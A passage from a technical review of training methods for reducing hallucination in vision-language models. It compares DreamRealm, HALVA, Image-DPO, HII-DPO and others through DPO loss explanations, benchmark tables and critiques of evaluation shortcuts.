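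| Edits based on mistakes, ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7 | 68.7 | 82.9 | 12.3 |
| Edits based on mistakes, matching | 80.0 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 8.7 |

Fine-tuning on the original images alone lowered CHAIRs by 19.3 points, nearly nine-tenths of the full method's improvement. Random edits lowered it slightly more than edits based on the model's mistakes. The fall in caption errors is therefore weak evidence for DreamRealm's central idea. The model may have learned to write shorter or more cautious captions, but the paper doesn't report how long the captions are or how many real objects they mention.

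HallusionBench, which includes many questions about charts and visual illusions, gives much better evidence. Training on the original images lowered the score by 9.5 points, and training on random edits lowered it slightly. Edits based on the model's mistakes raised it by 3.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 8.4 with matching. Both the choice of edits and the new loss seem to matter. However, the paper doesn't give the number of random edits, so some of the difference could come from the amount of data.

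Both comparisons contributed. The HallusionBench score was 76.6 without the image comparison and 75.2 without the answer comparison. Ordinary preference training on the same edits gave a score of 69.1, lower than the untrained model's.

The gains also depended on what the edits covered. About 40 per cent of the edited examples were counting questions and 9 per cent were about charts. The three models improved by 3.9 to 22.3 points on HallusionBench's chart questions, and all three also improved on AMBER's questions about numbers. The results do not show that a model trained to detect changes in number will also detect an unexpected activity or material.

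Another possible weakness is that every original image is paired with the true answer and every edited image with an answer that was wrong for the original. A model could learn to detect traces of editing and, when it finds them, switch to its second-choice answer. Random edits would presumably leave similar traces, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole difference on HallusionBench. A simple safeguard would be to have the editor redraw each original without changing its content, so that traces of editing no longer indicated which answer was correct.

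### The DPO loss

Most preference training in this field uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x and an image v, let y⁺ be the better response and y⁻ the worse one. The loss is:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x, v) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | x, v)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x, v) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | x, v)] )

- **π** is the probability that the model gives a response during training.
- **π₀** is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy made before training. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely the response has become.
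- **β** sets how strongly these changes affect the loss.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training makes the better response 1.5 times as likely and the worse one half as likely. The better response's fraction is then 3 times the worse one's, so σ gives 3/4 and the loss falls to 0.29.

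The loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the two responses change relative to each other. A model can therefore reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one's likelihood falls further. The model can also reduce the loss without using the image. If many pairs have "clock" in the better response and "surfboard" in the worse one, the model may learn to write "clock" more often for every photograph.

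### Changing a phrase in the response

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) altered only the responses. Their method, HALVA, replaces true phrases in a correct description with false ones, such as "white shirt" with "black dress". Some replacements are things that often appear with the originals in a large image dataset, and a language model suggests others. The loss compares only the phrases that differ, and a second term penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour.

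With 21,500 examples, HALVA lowered CHAIRs from 50.0 to 41.4 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, but only from 47.2 to 45.4 for the 13B version. The smaller model's captions also became about 8 per cent shorter. Shorter captions probably explain only part of the improvement, since the share of mentioned objects that were wrong also fell by about a quarter, from 15.4 to 11.7 per cent.

Caption length matters more in the comparison with EOS, another training method. EOS's CHAIRs of 40.2 was slightly lower than HALVA's, but its captions were a fifth shorter than the original model's, and Google Research reports that they lost detail. Google Research also reports that HALVA mentioned more of the real objects than a third method, HA-DPO, and hallucinated less on the same test.

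HALVA's false phrases are plausible, but they are not necessarily mistakes the model would make. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) compared false captions based on a model's own tendencies with false captions that GPT-4o wrote using HALVA's method. The first kind worked better for both objects and actions, which agrees with DreamRealm's results on HallusionBench.

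### Three images for one question

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, ViLP, and a training method. ViLP has 300 questions with three images each. Each question begins with a fact that suggests the usual answer. One question states that microscopes are used to view tiny organisms, then asks what equipment is being used to view them in the image. The usual answer, "microscope", is correct for one image. The other two show something else being used, such as a stapler. The researchers made the images with image generators, sometimes producing hundreds before one fitted the question.

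People answered 98.3 per cent of the questions about the 600 unusual images correctly. GPT-4o scored 66.2 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.0 and LLaVA-1.5 7B 29.7. Without any image, GPT-4o gave the usual answer 92.3 per cent of the time and never gave an unusual one, so a model has to use the unusual images to score well on them.

Removing the opening fact raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's score from 29.7 to 37.7 per cent, as we would expect if the fact strengthened a misleading prior. But it lowered GPT-4o's score from 66.2 to 56.0 per cent. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fact helped GPT-4o identify what the question was about.

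Some errors on ViLP do not come from a language prior. The test requires a one-word answer, and Cambrian-8B often wrote more. It scored 8.7 per cent, but about 48 per cent when the researchers counted correct answers in the wrong format. A few questions are also debatable. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower in Beijing, one model recognised architecture like Tiananmen's but answered "Paris", because that is where the tower stands.

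### Keeping the answer and damaging the image

The training method, Image-DPO, keeps the question and answer the same and compares two images. In the DPO loss, the better and worse responses become the same answer A with a good image v⁺ and a damaged image v⁻:

loss = −log σ( α log [π(A | x, v⁺) ÷ π₀(A | x, v⁺)] − α log [π(A | x, v⁻) ÷ π₀(A | x, v⁻)] )

Here α has the same function as β. The paper's main formula leaves out the logarithms, although its derivation includes them. A model that ignores the image gives A the same probability both times, so its loss stays at 0.69 whatever it learns about the text. DreamRealm's image comparison has the same advantage.

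The model being trained suggests new images or edits, image generators produce them, and the model writes questions and answers about the results. A program then pairs each image with a blurred or pixelated copy, or with a version in which one object is changed. Luo and colleagues made 800,000 of these pairs for LLaVA-1.5 and 400,000 for Cambrian-8B.

| Model | ViLP, unusual images | MM-Vet, general ability | CHAIRs |
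|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 29.7 → 34.2 | 31.1 → 32.3 | 49.1 → 45.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35.3 → 38.2 | 36.1 → 37.5 | 48.3 → 42.6 |
| Cambrian-8B | 8.7 → 20.8 | 51.4 → 51.7 | 14.5 → 11.4 |

The improvements are consistent but small, except for Cambrian-8B's 12-point gain on ViLP, which could largely reflect better use of the one-word format. General ability did not fall. The paper does not report caption coverage.

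The researchers also tested ordinary DPO on LLaVA-1.5 7B, with images made by the same process, but comparing good and bad answers instead of images. It scored 31.3 on ViLP, and 31.0 when it also trained on damaged images. Exposure to damaged images alone therefore can't explain Image-DPO's score of 34.2. Comparing images seems to account for about 3 of the 4.5 points gained, or 19 of the 600 answers.

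That is a modest improvement for 800,000 pairs, and the design of the pairs may be one reason. A model can easily detect heavy blur, so it could reduce the loss by making every answer less likely for blurred images, without checking any object. Many of the questions also don't depend on the image. In one example, the model generated a question about the purpose of a motorcycle's kickstand and the answer that it keeps the motorcycle upright when parked. That answer is still correct when the photograph is blurred, so making it less likely teaches the model nothing about what is in the picture.

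### Removing an expected object

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes that strongly suggest a missing object, such as a bathroom without its sink. An object detector finds one of COCO's 80 kinds of object in a photograph, and a program covers it. These two steps repeat until the detector no longer finds the object. The model then describes the altered image ten times, and the program keeps the image only if at least five descriptions still name the covered object.

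For training, the model writes several possible next sentences for a description of such an image, and the detector checks the objects named in each. Each pair has two sentences that continue the same text, one naming only objects the detector finds and the other naming at least one it doesn't. Training applies the ordinary DPO loss to these pairs. The photographs came from a set of 8,000, but the paper does not give the number of pairs.

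Yang and colleagues used the same masking procedure on other photographs to build a test of about 800 images. The table compares versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also compares individual sentences but uses unaltered photographs. VQAv2 and MM-Vet measure general ability.

| Version | CHAIRs | Covered object named in description | "Yes" to covered object | VQAv2 | MM-Vet |
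|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7 | 68.6 | 52.2 | 78.5 | 31.0 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 38.8 | 38.3 | 78.4 | 32.6 |
| Random objects covered | 9.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 78.0 | 32.8 |
| HII-DPO | 4.0 | 18.8 | 28.1 | 77.8 | 33.8 |
| SENTINEL with image comparison | 1.5 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 77.0 | 32.2 |

On ordinary photographs, HII-DPO lowered CHAIRs by 48.7 points, but SENTINEL had already lowered it by 47.2 without covering any part of the images. Training on individual sentences seems to matter far more than altering the images. HII-DPO's results support this, since its CHAIRs was 12.5 when it compared whole responses instead of sentences.

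The altered images made a much larger difference on the masked test, where HII-DPO named the covered object half as often as SENTINEL. But this test uses the same kind of edit as the training data. The tuned model may have learned not to guess when it sees a covered area, which would help less when an expected object is simply absent. In one example, it described the black area as a "black background" that contrasts with a tree trunk, so it treated the mask as part of the scene. Tests on photographs in which plausible background replaces the object would show whether the improvement extends beyond masks.

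Choosing images that mislead the model worked better than covering objects at random. Without a comparison to unaltered photographs that mislead the model equally often, we can't tell whether covering objects helped or only selecting difficult examples did.

The results also depended heavily on settings. CHAIRs was 4.0 when the detector's confidence threshold was 0.35, but rose to 7.2 at a threshold of 0.25 and 9.3 at 0.45. These differences are larger than HII-DPO's advantage over SENTINEL, and the researchers compared the settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results.

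Newer models also improved. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, CHAIRs fell from 15.0 to 2.8, while MM-Vet fell from 72.0 to 69.8. Before training, this model wrongly answered "yes" to only 3.6 per cent of direct questions about covered objects but named them in 47.0 per cent of its descriptions. This matches the earlier finding that LLaVA-1.5 often rejected objects from its own captions.

### Saying less and saying "no"

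The correct answer to every yes-or-no question in the masked test is "no". A model that always said "no" would get a perfect score, so the fall from 52.2 to 28.1 per cent could reflect either better use of the image or a new habit of answering "no". Adding an equal number of questions about visible objects would help to show which. DreamRealm is less prone to this problem because each false answer becomes correct for another image, so no single answer is always right.

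Descriptions have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues report three of AMBER's measures for descriptions, but not the share of real objects that a description mentions. In one example, the original model named a refrigerator, an oven, a microwave, bottles, a plant and a chair in a kitchen. HII-DPO's description was about as long but named only jars and a stove. Some of the original model's objects may not have been there, but CHAIR would reward the change even if they all were. Measuring length alone would not reveal such omissions either.

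The last row of the table shows the risk more clearly. Yang and colleagues added image comparisons to SENTINEL's training, with the original photographs as the good images and the masked ones as the bad images. Hallucination fell to its lowest level, but the model scored lower than SENTINEL on all four general tests. The researchers explain that most of a caption is still true when one object is masked, yet the training loss lowers the probability of the whole caption. They also report that the model gave shorter responses and was less likely to describe details. DreamRealm's image comparison should cause less of this harm, because its reviewers removed answers that were also true of another image for the same question.

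### Retests of earlier methods

Researchers who propose a new method usually retest older ones for comparison. Although they have a reason to favour their own method, their retests are the closest thing available to independent evidence. These retests show that a large fall in caption errors does not necessarily make a model better at answering questions about images.

In Yang and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5 7B, training with RLAIF-V, which uses preferences from another model's feedback, lowered the model's CHAIRs score from 52.7 to 7.8, but also lowered its HallusionBench score from 46.9 to 35.4. An earlier method that compares images, mDPO, lowered CHAIRs to 30.7, but accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 58.2 to 47.3 per cent.

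Luo and colleagues tested five existing methods on ViLP's unusual images. Three of them, including RLHF-V, scored no higher than the original LLaVA-1.5 7B. Although HA-DPO trains on better and worse responses rather than on damaged images, it scored 33.0, only 1.2 points below Image-DPO.

DreamRealm's comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret because many of those methods use older base models. Three use the same base model as DreamRealm, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. One of these, MED, trains on small image edits that are not based on the model's own mistakes. Cui and colleagues found that DreamRealm did much better than MED on HallusionBench (73.1 against 63.2), but MED did slightly better on MMVP pairs (60.0 against 59.3) and on CHAIRs, where lower is better (9.0 against 11.7). They did not test Image-DPO or HII-DPO.
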